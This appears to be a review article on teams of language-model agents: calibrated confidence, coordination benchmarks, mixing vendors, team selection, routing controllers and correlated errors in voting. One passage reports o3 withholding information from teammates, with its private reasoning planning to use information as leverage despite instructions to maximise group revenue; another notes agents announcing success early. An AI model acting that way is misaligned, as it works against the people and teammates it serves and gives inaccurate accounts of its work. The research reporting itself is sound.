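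This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that moves given a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. Language models are often overconfident, and they can drift towards whatever their partner said last. Shi and colleagues correct for both with a small neural network for each round of the conversation, trained on 100 mazes with known solutions. Each network takes an agent's stated probabilities and the partner's previous corrected message, and returns probabilities that better match how often each move was right. The partner sees only the corrected probabilities.

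They tested the method on a version of the split maze with one correct route. Pairs of agents exchanged four short messages about the next move, and a maze counted as solved only if every move was right. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, the models' own stated probabilities worked no better than plain actions. For GPT-4.1 mini, they worked slightly better. Correcting the stated probabilities at least doubled the average success rate for all four models.

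Much of that gain may come from the layout of the mazes. They ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favoring up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5.4 nano, the rule did about as well as the neural networks. For GPT-5, the networks did slightly better, so they had learned something beyond the direction of the goal.

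Sending the partner's full reply instead of probabilities did not help GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5.4 nano. Both solved almost no mazes this way, although GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map. A long reply is useful only if the receiving model can extract the relevant facts.

Every pair in this experiment used two copies of one OpenAI model. Mixed-vendor teams have another reason to check calibration, because "80% sure" may mean something different from each model. The correction would also be harder to apply in these teams because it depends on both the speaker and the partner's previous message. An operator would probably have to refit it for each pairing and after each model update, and separate developers may not have any scored conversations to fit it on. A simpler step is to log each agent's stated confidence alongside the outcomes and ignore the stated confidence if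 it doesn't match them.

### Three agents in a survival game

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* introduces ALEM, a much longer test. Three agents (a warrior, a forager and a miner) explore a simulated world, where they gather materials, make tools, build and fight. Agents can attempt each other's specialties, but at the hardest setting these attempts succeed only 10% of the time. Each agent can send messages to the whole team and keep private notes.

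The benchmark has two main scores, each a percentage of the available reward. The base score covers ordinary progress, such as making a tool. The coordination score covers tasks that need several agents. Either the agents act on the same target in the same step, or one starts the task and a teammate finishes it within a short time.

Ability on base tasks and ability to coordinate often diverge. At the hardest setting, a team of three GPT-5.4 agents scored 11.8% on base tasks but 4.2% on coordination. A team of three Gemini 3.1 Pro agents scored 13.8% on base tasks and 17.5% on coordination. Three of the researchers scored 24.4% on base tasks and 18.9% on coordination in a single session at that setting.

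The researchers also tested six mixed line-ups and compared each with the average of three same-model teams, one for each model in the line-up. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Warrior, forager, miner | Vendors | Coordination | Base tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | Google | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | Google | −6.9 | −0.1 |
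| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | Google, OpenAI | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | Google, OpenAI, Alibaba | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B | OpenAI, Google, Alibaba | −3.0 | +1.8 |

On average, the teams of mixed models lost 3.3 points on coordination and gained 1.1 on base tasks. Vendor differences can't explain the loss, because the three teams that used only Google models lost more on average (3.8 points) than the three mixed-vendor teams (2.7 points). An all-Google team also had the largest loss.

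The researchers suggest that different models may have to align their conventions and planning horizons. The scoring rules could explain part of the pattern more simply. A team is rewarded for a base task if any member completes it, so one strong agent can lift a weak team above the average. A coordination task needs two or three agents to perform well at once, so one weak agent can spoil it. A mix of strong and weak models would therefore tend to gain on base tasks and lose on coordination even if the models understood each other perfectly.

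An average is also an easy baseline to beat. On both scores, all six mixed teams did worse than the best same-model team built from one of their three models. The four that included Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 5.0% and 8.6% on coordination, at most about half the score of three Gemini agents, so an operator with access to that model had no reason to mix. Most of the mixed-team results come from ten runs per team, and the researchers treat them as initial evidence.

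The second and third rows of the table show the same three models in different roles. The team scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner and the two Gemma models also in different roles. Changing the roles therefore changed the score by more than the gap between the average Google-only team and the average mixed-vendor team.

### What agents need to tell each other

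Removing messages from ALEM hurt coordination more than removing private notes or reducing reasoning. Without messages, coordination fell from 17.5% to 5.3% for the Gemini 3.1 Pro team and from 8.8% to 3.8% for the Gemma 4 31B team, while base scores changed much less. Each team used copies of a single model, so even identical models could not infer each other's plans well enough from what they saw.

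The content of the messages may help explain why Gemini coordinated better than Gemma. The researchers had another model label a sample of messages from all three difficulty levels.

| Content | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a shared target | 39.1% | 30.6% |
| Assigns an action to a teammate | 41.1% | 31.1% |
| Coordinates timing | 35.7% | 21.7% |

The gap is widest for timing, which is essential when two agents have to strike the same target in the same step. Gemini was also more likely than Gemma to record a plan from its reasoning in its notes or messages (88.8% of the time, compared with 60.3%). Teammates can't see a plan that exists only in an agent's reasoning or private notes, so the harness should prompt agents to send any step that depends on another agent.

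Agents need more than a message channel to work together well. In the paired-coding experiment described by Stanford HAI, two agents could message each other in real time while working on more than 650 software tasks, but they still did poorly. The experiment compared two agents with one, so it provides no evidence about mixing vendors.

### Groups that cannot talk

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) tested coordination without messages. Each member of a group picks a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. The table gives the average number of rounds needed, counting unsolved games as 15. The same-model column shows the range across models from DeepSeek, Google and Meta under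 two prompting styles.

| Feedback and group size | Humans | Same-model groups | Mixed-model groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact error, 2–3 players | 4.3 | 5.0–11.3 | 13.8 |
| Exact error, 4–7 players | 8.7 | 8.1–15.0 | 15.0 |
| Exact error, 10–17 players | 11.1 | 11.6–15.0 | 15.0 |
| Too high or too low, 2–3 players | 9.3 | 6.7–9.0 | 8.4 |
| Too high or too low, 4–7 players | 10.8 | 7.6–12.5 | 11.0 |
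| Too high or too low, 10–17 players | 12.9 | 12.4–14.6 | 14.1 |

Mixed groups performed within the range of same-model groups when feedback was simple. With exact feedback, small mixed groups did worse than every same-model group, and larger mixed groups reached the 15-round limit.

Exact feedback can make things worse because every agent may try to correct the whole error. If the total is 30 too low and three agents each add 30, the new total is 60 too high. On average, the language-model groups corrected by about 1.4 times the error, and human groups by about 0.8 times. Some people also kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to adjust. No language model did this, and mixing models did not noticeably reduce how often the agents changed their numbers.

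Maini and colleagues don't establish why mixed groups did so badly with exact feedback. Copies of one model may divide an error in more similar ways than different models do. Agents that share a budget or a queue could face the same problem if they all react to the same reading. A simple remedy is to make one agent responsible for corrections and tell the others not to adjust.

### Fifteen days in a shared world

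*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, set in a simulated town that runs in real time and has more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools. Agents remember past events, keep diaries and track their relationships. They can also vote on proposed rules, which take effect with 70% approval.

The company behind the platform, Emergence AI, ran five towns for 15 days with the same roles and rules. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth had a mixed population. The towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. Agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents on the same models in the single-model towns. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends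 partly on the agents around it, so testing each model alone can't certify a mixed population.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study provides limited support for it. Each condition had only one town, and small early events can compound over 15 days, so two towns with the same population might also have diverged. The agents also had no common task, so the experiment can't show whether mixing vendors made them more or less effective as a team. The early divergence still gives operators a practical reason to check in the first days whether a long-running mixed system is behaving as expected, instead of waiting for a final result.

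### Running a long conversation

The operator first decides which agent starts the conversation. For a mixed pair, they should run a sample of tasks in both orders and keep the order that performs better. If the better opener is expensive, relay inference is worth testing as a third option.

The opening message should define the notation, list what the sender can and can't see, and ask for the missing information. For the warehouse job, the planner might write: "I write positions as (row, column), counted from 1 at the top left. I have the floor map but not the robots' schedules. Please send the schedules for row 2 and tell me which cell you think we are blocking." If the coder had swapped row and column, its answer to the last request would reveal the mistake before any code was written.

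The harness should also make clear who is speaking. If a partner's messages arrive as user messages, a model may agree with them too readily. Davidson and colleagues told each model that it was talking to another agent and labeled every forwarded message. They did not measure how much this helped.

Agents should confirm the overall plan once they have combined their information. They should confirm again before any step that is hard to undo or that two agents must take together, stating who acts, when, and what happens if one is late. But confirming every small step can waste messages. In the maze, where the rules required agreement on each move, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept asking its partner to agree to a move they had already settled.

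Several signs in a transcript suggest that coordination is failing:

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent describes its own information in the first few messages. | They have no common picture and are working step by step. | Have both send what they know before they continue. |
| The agents report contradictory facts about the same thing. | They may be using different notation. | Have each restate one known position or value in words. |
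| An agent keeps asking for agreement on a finished step. | The conversation is in a loop. | Have the harness record the step as settled and ask for the next one. |
| An agent announces success early. | It has lost track of the task's state. | Check the result with a test outside the conversation. |
| The same quantity swings back and forth. | Several agents are correcting the same error. | Give one agent responsibility for it. |

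The second sign appeared in the conversation between the two grok-3 agents. The first agent's map showed a clear path at (1, 2), but its partner reported a wall there. Both maps came from the same maze, so a real contradiction was impossible. The first agent apologized and accepted the wall, when it should have asked which number was the row. Grok 3 Mini handled a similar conflict better. Its partner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported a wall where it had earlier reported a path. Grok pointed out the inconsistency, and Gemini checked its map and corrected itself.

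A transcript without disagreements is not necessarily a good one. Conversations opened by weak models contained somewhat fewer disagreements than those opened by medium-strength models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Davidson and colleagues think weak models may simply object less. A monitor that counts only disagreements would miss pairs that agree on the wrong route.

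## Choosing which model does which job

Deciding which agent speaks first is a small part of a larger choice. An operator with access to several vendors' models has to decide which of them join the team and which role each one takes. Five candidate models and three roles allow 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 teams if one model can fill several roles, and few operators can afford to test them all. A cheaper procedure has four steps:

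1. List the roles, with what each one receives and what it has to produce.
2. Test every candidate in every role while everything else stays fixed.
3. Keep the best two candidates for each role and test how they work together.
4. Run the winning team on fresh tasks, alongside the best single agent and the best same-model team.

In this example, the second step takes 15 tests and the third takes eight, for a total of 23 instead of 125. The shortcut can miss a model that gets mediocre results with the fixed team but works well with one particular partner.

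### Testing one role at a time

X-MAS, in which Ye and colleagues tested 27 models on five jobs, is a good guide to the second step. They gave every model the same question and draft answer to test revising, and the same three answers in the same order to test combining answers. A plan is harder to score because it has no single right answer, so they had a fixed set of other models carry out each plan and counted how often the final answer was right.

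Swapping two models between roles can show which role matters more. In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) split an airline's customer-service agent between two models. One worked out what the customer wanted and called the tools, and the other wrote the reply. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed over five runs, with models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Mistral.

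| Understands the request and calls tools | Writes the reply | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral Large | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | 36.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral Large | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.7 |

The score depends mostly on the model that understands the request, probably because that model also makes the tool calls. An operator could therefore use the better model for that job and a cheaper one for the replies. Kim and colleagues highlight the rise from 26.3% to 36.1% when Qwen replaced Llama in understanding the request. But that team scored only 3.2 points higher than Qwen doing both jobs, and Mistral Large alone did about as well as the best mixes. The margins of error run from 1 to 6 points, so the order of the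 top few teams could easily change.

### The case for mixing in X-MAS

Ye and colleagues used their test results to assign models to roles in four team designs, some existing and some new, without changing the instructions or the order of work. They began with four chat models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Mistral. Averaged over five subjects, the mixed teams scored 2.3 to 5.7 points above the best same-model team of the same design. The largest gain in mathematics was 8.4 points, from 82.0% to 90.4%.

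Some of these gains can't come from mixing, because three of the 20 "mixed" teams used one model for every role, according to the study's list of role assignments. For example, the science team in the debate design ran entirely on Qwen2.5-32B but scored 39.2%, compared with 32.8% for the Qwen2.5-32B baseline. A medical team that ran entirely on Mistral's model scored 5.6 points above the matching Mistral baseline. If the list is correct, identical teams' scores can differ by about six points, which is as large as most of the reported gains.

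The best-known results come from adding a reasoning model. The candidates were Qwen2.5-72B, a chat model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME-2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition.

| Team design | All chat model | All reasoning model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 20.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
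| LLM-Debate | 16.7 | 26.7 | 56.7 |
| DyLAN | 20.0 | 40.0 | 63.3 |
| X-MAS-Proto | 23.3 | 0.0 | 70.0 |

The headline gains are measured from different baselines. AgentVerse's rise from 20% to 50% starts from the chat-model team, while DyLAN's rise from 40% to 63% starts from the reasoning-model team. DyLAN's gain over its chat-model team was 43 points.

Much of the mixed teams' gain over the chat-model teams could come from having a stronger solver. When the models answered mathematics questions alone, the reasoning model got 79.0% right and Qwen2.5-72B got 68.8%. In every mixed team, the reasoning model solved the problems and the chat model had at most one supporting job. Ye and colleagues don't report how the reasoning model did alone on AIME-2024, so the mixed teams may not have beaten it.

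The two zeros need another explanation, since a model that can answer most mathematics questions should solve at least a few of these. Formatting is a likely cause. In AgentVerse and X-MAS-Proto, one agent has to write a list of roles or ideas that the software can parse, and the mixed teams gave this job to the chat model. No reasoning model ranked in the top three for planning in any subject, so mixing may have fixed a step where the all-reasoning teams failed. That would help an operator, but a better parser might have done the same.

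The debate result is the weakest. Its mixed team for mathematics used the reasoning model in both roles, so the rise from 26.7% to 56.7% came from something other than mixing models, such as a different setting.

These experiments used a small model related to R1. The vehicle-routing experiment paired the full R1 with GPT-4o. That pair also did better with the reasoning model, R1, as the solver, but its lead over an all-R1 team was much smaller.

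Choosing a mix of models without testing it is risky. Ye and colleagues also tried five plausible mixes picked without looking at test results. Three did slightly better than the same-model teams, one did slightly worse than the best same-model team, and one solved only 24.8% of the mathematics problems.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

Different models can take different roles, or several models can do the same job and have their answers combined. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six open models, called proposers, answer a question independently. In the next layer, the same six models each read all the answers and wrote an improved one. A final model, the aggregator, combined the results.

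In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's responses to 805 everyday instructions with GPT-4's responses. After correcting for length, the team's win rate was 65.1% and GPT-4o's was 57.5%, but the team needed 13 model calls per question, compared with one for GPT-4o.

To test whether diversity helped, Wang and colleagues compared six different proposers with one model that answered six times. With Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, the six different models had a win rate of 61.3% and the repeated model 56.7%. How strongly this supports mixing models depends on which model gave the repeated answers. The next table shows how well each model did as a proposer for Qwen1.5-110B and as the aggregator of answers from all six.

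| Model | As proposer | As aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-8x22B | 63.8 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| DBRX | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 54.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 53.3 | 59.3 |

Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7% as a proposer, the same as the repeated model, so it was probably the model used in that comparison. WizardLM scored 63.8% in the same role, higher than the 61.3% for all six models together.

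In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. Their method, Self-MoA, takes six answers from the best single model and combines them. With WizardLM as the proposer, Self-MoA won 65.7% of comparisons, against 59.1% for the six different models. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier study had repeated a weaker model.

Despite its name, the winning team used models from two vendors. Microsoft's WizardLM wrote the answers, and Alibaba's Qwen combined them. The result is evidence against having weaker models propose answers alongside a strong one, but not against using different vendors' models for proposing and combining. WizardLM was the best at proposing answers but only third-best at combining them, so a single overall ranking would have misplaced it in one of the two roles.

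### Average quality against diversity

Li and colleagues explain their result as a trade-off. Adding different models makes the proposed answers more varied, but it lowers their average quality if the new models are weaker. The researchers built about 70 groups of six proposers for each of three benchmarks and fitted the equation

*t* = α*q* + β*d* + γ

Here *t* is the team's accuracy, *q* is the proposers' average accuracy, and *d* measures how many effectively different answers they give. Both *q* and *d* are measured in standard deviations, so α and β are comparable.

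| Benchmark | α (quality) | β (diversity) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUX (reasoning about code) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Quality and diversity both improved accuracy, but quality helped more. On CRUX, a change that lowers quality by one standard deviation has to raise diversity by more than three standard deviations to keep accuracy the same. On MMLU, it has to raise diversity by about 1.4. The equation accounts for roughly 70% to 77% of the variation in accuracy, so it is a useful guide but can't replace a test of the actual team.

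The three models in these groups specialized in general knowledge, code and mathematics. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the aggregator, repeating the right specialist beat all 13 mixed groups on every benchmark. Choosing the right specialist requires knowing the type of question in advance. When the questions came from all three benchmarks and the team didn't know which, repeating the best all-round model scored 59.7%, and the best mix scored 60.0%. Only two of the 13 mixes did better than repetition, so the 0.3-point lead may be luck.

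Mixing is more promising when the models are equally good. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each answered about 66% of questions correctly alone. Combining three answers from each gave 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama. Mixing was therefore slightly better, on average, than choosing one of the two models at random and repeating it. In another test, Li and colleagues started with 30 combined answers from Qwen2-7B. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a coding model that was 5% weaker at the task lowered it by more than 1.5%.

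### Selecting a team by score

Later work turned this trade-off into a method for choosing a team. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, selected teams of three from 11 open models of similar size, each from a different developer, to answer multiple-choice questions. The method works as follows:

1. Every model answers a set of practice questions with known answers. The researchers record its accuracy and the probability it gives to each option.
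2. For each pair of models, they measure how far the two fail on the same questions. If both are right on *a* questions, both are wrong on *d*, and only one or the other is right on *b* and *c*, the measure is (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*).
3. They also measure how differently each pair spreads its probabilities over the options. Two models can choose the same answer but disagree about the next most likely one.
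4. They average both pair measures over several benchmarks to reduce noise.
5. They score possible teams, starting from each model in turn and adding whichever candidate raises the score most. The highest-scoring team wins.

The measure in the second step can distinguish between pairs of models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 70 of 100 questions. If both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20, the measure is 0.85. If both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10, it is 0.11, and at least one model is right on 90 questions instead of 80.

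The score for a team is

score = *z*(*A*) + 0.13 *z*(*E*) + 0.05 *z*(*D*)

*A* is the members' average accuracy, *E* is one minus their average result in the second step, and *D* is their average difference in probabilities. The function *z* puts all three on one scale by measuring how many standard errors the team lies above the candidate pool's average. Because the weights are small, complementarity mainly decides between teams of similar accuracy.

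On seven benchmarks, the selected teams averaged 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for teams of the three most accurate models. The method chose the same team as accuracy alone on four of the seven and gained 1.4 to 2.4 points on the other three. On six further benchmarks, the average gain was 0.3 points. Choosing by accuracy alone therefore gave nearly the same results, so an operator could start with accuracy and check complementarity only when several candidates are nearly tied.

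In the same experiment, the best single model, sampled three times with a majority vote, reached only 71.9%, almost three points below even the teams chosen by accuracy alone. This differs from the older Self-MoA result, perhaps because all 11 candidates here were similar in size and none lowered the team's accuracy much. The methods of combining answers also differed. Neither result settles whether mixing models beats repeating one for agents on long tasks, because the models in this experiment only chose between fixed options.

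GPT-4o, tested alone, averaged 79.1%, well above any of the teams. A carefully chosen team of weaker models can still score lower than one stronger model. The method also requires the probability of each option, which some vendors don't reveal. An operator can leave out the last term of the score, since the teams still averaged 75.3% without it.

### A controller that criticizes drafts

A fixed team uses the same models for every task, although an easy question may not need the most expensive one. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller, a small model trained to choose which agent to use as the work proceeds. The controller first picks an agent to answer the question. It then reads the draft, writes a critique and either accepts the draft or picks an agent to improve it. That agent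 receives the question, the draft and the critique.

The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives a reward for good decisions. Half the reward was for choosing an agent that solved the problem, and half was for judging correctly whether a draft was right. A penalty discouraged the use of stronger agents. If the chosen agent answered correctly, the controller received 0.5 for choosing the strongest agent, 0.75 for the middle one and 1 for the weakest. The researchers aimed to use the strongest agent for at most 25% of calls.

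Fang and colleagues tested two pools of three agents on seven mathematics benchmarks. Both contained the same strongest agent, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Pool | Strongest agent alone | Earlier controller, Router-R1 | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models | 85.9% | 69.1% | 80.5% |
| One model each from Alibaba, Mistral and Meta | 85.9% | 66.5% | 82.3% |

The new controller was much better than Router-R1, which in this test chose one agent per question and had no chance to correct the choice. Most of the benefit came from allowing a second turn. But both pools did worse than the strongest agent alone, and without the penalty, the controller sent every question to that agent. The method makes fewer expensive calls but loses some accuracy, and the results provide no evidence that the weaker agents added anything the strongest one lacked.

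The saving may also be smaller than it looks. If questions take two calls on average, 25% of calls can mean one call to the strongest agent for every two questions. The controller's calls also cost money, and waiting for several drafts adds delay. The mixed-vendor pool scored slightly higher than the all-Qwen pool, but it also had a different controller, so the gap can't be attributed to the mix of vendors.

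The training depends on checking answers automatically. An operator whose tasks have no clear right answer would need another model or a person to judge each draft, and training with an unreliable judge could lead the controller to accept bad work.

### Good solvers and good teammates

The tests so far mostly measure whether a model can do a job, but a team member may also have to share information that others need. In one experiment from *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. Ten agents each held different pieces of information, and to complete a task, an agent had to collect four pieces, mostly from the others. Sharing was free, and all the agents had instructions to maximize the group's revenue.

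The researchers separated ability from willingness to share information by automating each half of the exchange in turn. When the software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the task. When the software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% and 99% in the same two tests. About 39% of o3's private reasoning notes, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, although the game had no market.

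This method separates the two causes less clearly for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game but reached only 17% when the software made the requests. An agent that receives many automatic requests may behave differently from one in a normal exchange, so the result may not measure willingness alone.

Across the eight models tested, general ability had almost no correlation with the group's result (*r* = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the gap between o3 and o3-mini is large enough that ranking models by general ability is not a safe way to choose them.

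Small changes to the setup helped considerably. A sharing bonus worth 10% of a task's value raised o3 from 17% to about 49% of the maximum. Three explicit rules (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit when ready) raised GPT-5-mini from 39% to about 77%. An operator can also have the harness forward information automatically, or give a model like o3 a role in which no other agent depends on it for information.

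In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) looked for a way to identify good teammates in advance using little compute. They had 41 open models play six games from behavioral economics and recorded each model's typical behavior. The same models then worked in teams, each with a shared budget, to analyze a dataset and write a scientific report. The analysis controlled for model size and for scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

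The most consistent predictor was how much a model withdrew in a game where players draw on a common pool to improve their own work. One poor contribution can ruin the group's output, but heavy withdrawals leave too little for everyone. Models that withdrew more wrote reports that were less accurate, less complete and lower in quality. The link was strongest for completeness, where a model that withdrew one standard deviation more scored about 0.23 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. For accuracy, the difference was only about 0.02.

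Results from the other games were mixed. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource was associated with higher quality in one game and lower quality in a nearly identical game that added penalties. Opposite results like these often appear when two measures overlap heavily. The analysis also treated 3,473 test conditions as separate observations, although each of the 41 models has only one set of game scores, so the margins of error are probably too narrow.

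Neither study tested mixed teams: all ten agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* ran on the same model at any one time, and Kumar and colleagues also describe single-model teams. A model that bargains with its own copies might share freely with a generous partner or exploit it. The games are still useful for screening candidates, since a reliable profile takes about as long as three runs of the science task. The operator can then check the real pairings in the third step of the selection procedure by logging how often each agent gives its partner the information the partner requests.

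## Voting across vendors and the problem of shared mistakes

When several models answer the same question, the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. A vote can correct a mistake only if most of the models don't make it. Suppose five models are each right 80% of the time. If they fail independently, at least three of the five are right on about 94% of questions. If all five always fail on the same questions, the majority is right on 80%, and four of the five calls add nothing. Real models fall between these extremes, so using models from different vendors isn't enough unless they also make different mistakes.

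### The effective number of voters

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information overlapping observations contain. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply it to teams of agents. Let ρ be the error correlation, which is 0 when two models fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. Then *n* voters are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

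independent voters. Five voters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 5/1.8, or about 2.8. With a correlation of 0.6 they are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. The number can never rise above 1/ρ, so at 0.6 even a thousand voters are worth less than 1.7.

The formula comes from the variance of the share of voters who are right. For *n* independent voters with accuracy *p*, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent voters that would have the same variance. The calculation assumes all voters are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation.

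Bertalanič and Fortuna use a normal curve to convert the resulting number of voters into an accuracy. For five voters who are each right 80% of the time, this gives a correct majority on about 89% of questions at a correlation of 0.2 and 82% at 0.6. These estimates are rough, since the same method gives 95% for independent voters, where the exact figure is 94%.

In a team with several copies of each model, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of agents. If copies of one model have a correlation of 0.8 and models from different vendors 0.4, a team with one agent from each of two vendors is equivalent to 1.43 independent voters, and a team with three from each is equivalent to 1.58. A team with one agent from each of three vendors is equivalent to 1.67, so adding an agent from a third vendor helps more than adding four copies of the existing models.

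### Agreement on wrong answers

Error correlation counts all wrong answers alike, but the result of a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers match. If two of five models are right, the right answer wins when the other three each give a different wrong answer, but loses when all three give the same one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of agreement in two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. They used a regression to estimate how agreement changes with the models' characteristics. The last three rows of the table give these changes in percentage points.

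| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong choices were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Actual agreement | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. A shared company or architecture raised agreement, but on Helm the models' accuracy mattered far more. Two strong models from different companies could therefore share more mistakes than two weak models from the same one.

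The study doesn't establish why accurate models agree more on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging, and they cite research that found similar internal representations in different models. The questions may also contribute. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option, missing information or an error in the answer key, which would cause a good model from any vendor to miss them.

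A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model either. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

### How much a change of vendor helps

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared error correlations within and between vendors for 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column of the table gives the effective number of voters, calculated from these correlations using the formula.

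| Questions | Same vendor | Different vendors | What five voters are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of mostly easy benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.6 → 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, multiple-choice) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.9 → 2.0 |

Moving from one vendor's models to several vendors' added less than a fifth of a voter. The same-vendor figures are for different models, such as Claude Opus and Claude Haiku. Repeated answers from a single model are much more alike, with a correlation of 0.80 in another of Chen's tests. A vote among different models from one vendor may therefore give most of the benefit of a mixed-vendor vote, if that vendor sells several good enough models.

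Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found a larger difference on medical questions, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a vendor and 0.4 to 0.5 between vendors. Their statistical model assumes that each language model has a hidden tendency to fail on each question, and the figures are estimated correlations between these tendencies, not between right-or-wrong results. The correlation between tendencies is usually higher. For one set of mathematics problems, Chen calculated 0.78 for the hidden tendencies and 0.53 for the results, so the two kinds of figure can't be used in the same formula.

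With the hidden correlation, Turkmen and colleagues derive the error rate that would remain with an unlimited number of voters of accuracy α:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For voters who are each right 80% of the time, the error floor is about 17% at a correlation of 0.75 and 10% at 0.45. One such model makes 20 mistakes in 100 questions. Voting can remove only about three of them if all the voters come from one vendor, but could remove about ten if they come from different vendors.

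### Thirty agents from one vendor or three

Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling on a rope together each pull less as the group grows, which is now called the Ringelmann effect. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked for a similar effect in teams of up to 30 agents. The agents answered a question, discussed it over two more rounds and then voted. Some teams used only Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, while others had equal numbers of that model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B.

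The table shows how varied the final answers of 30 agents were. A score of 1 means that all the agents gave the same answer, and a score of 2 means as much variety as an even split between two answers.

| Task | All Qwen | Qwen, Llama and Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (academic questions) | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard (school mathematics with large numbers) | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 1.15 | 1.27 |

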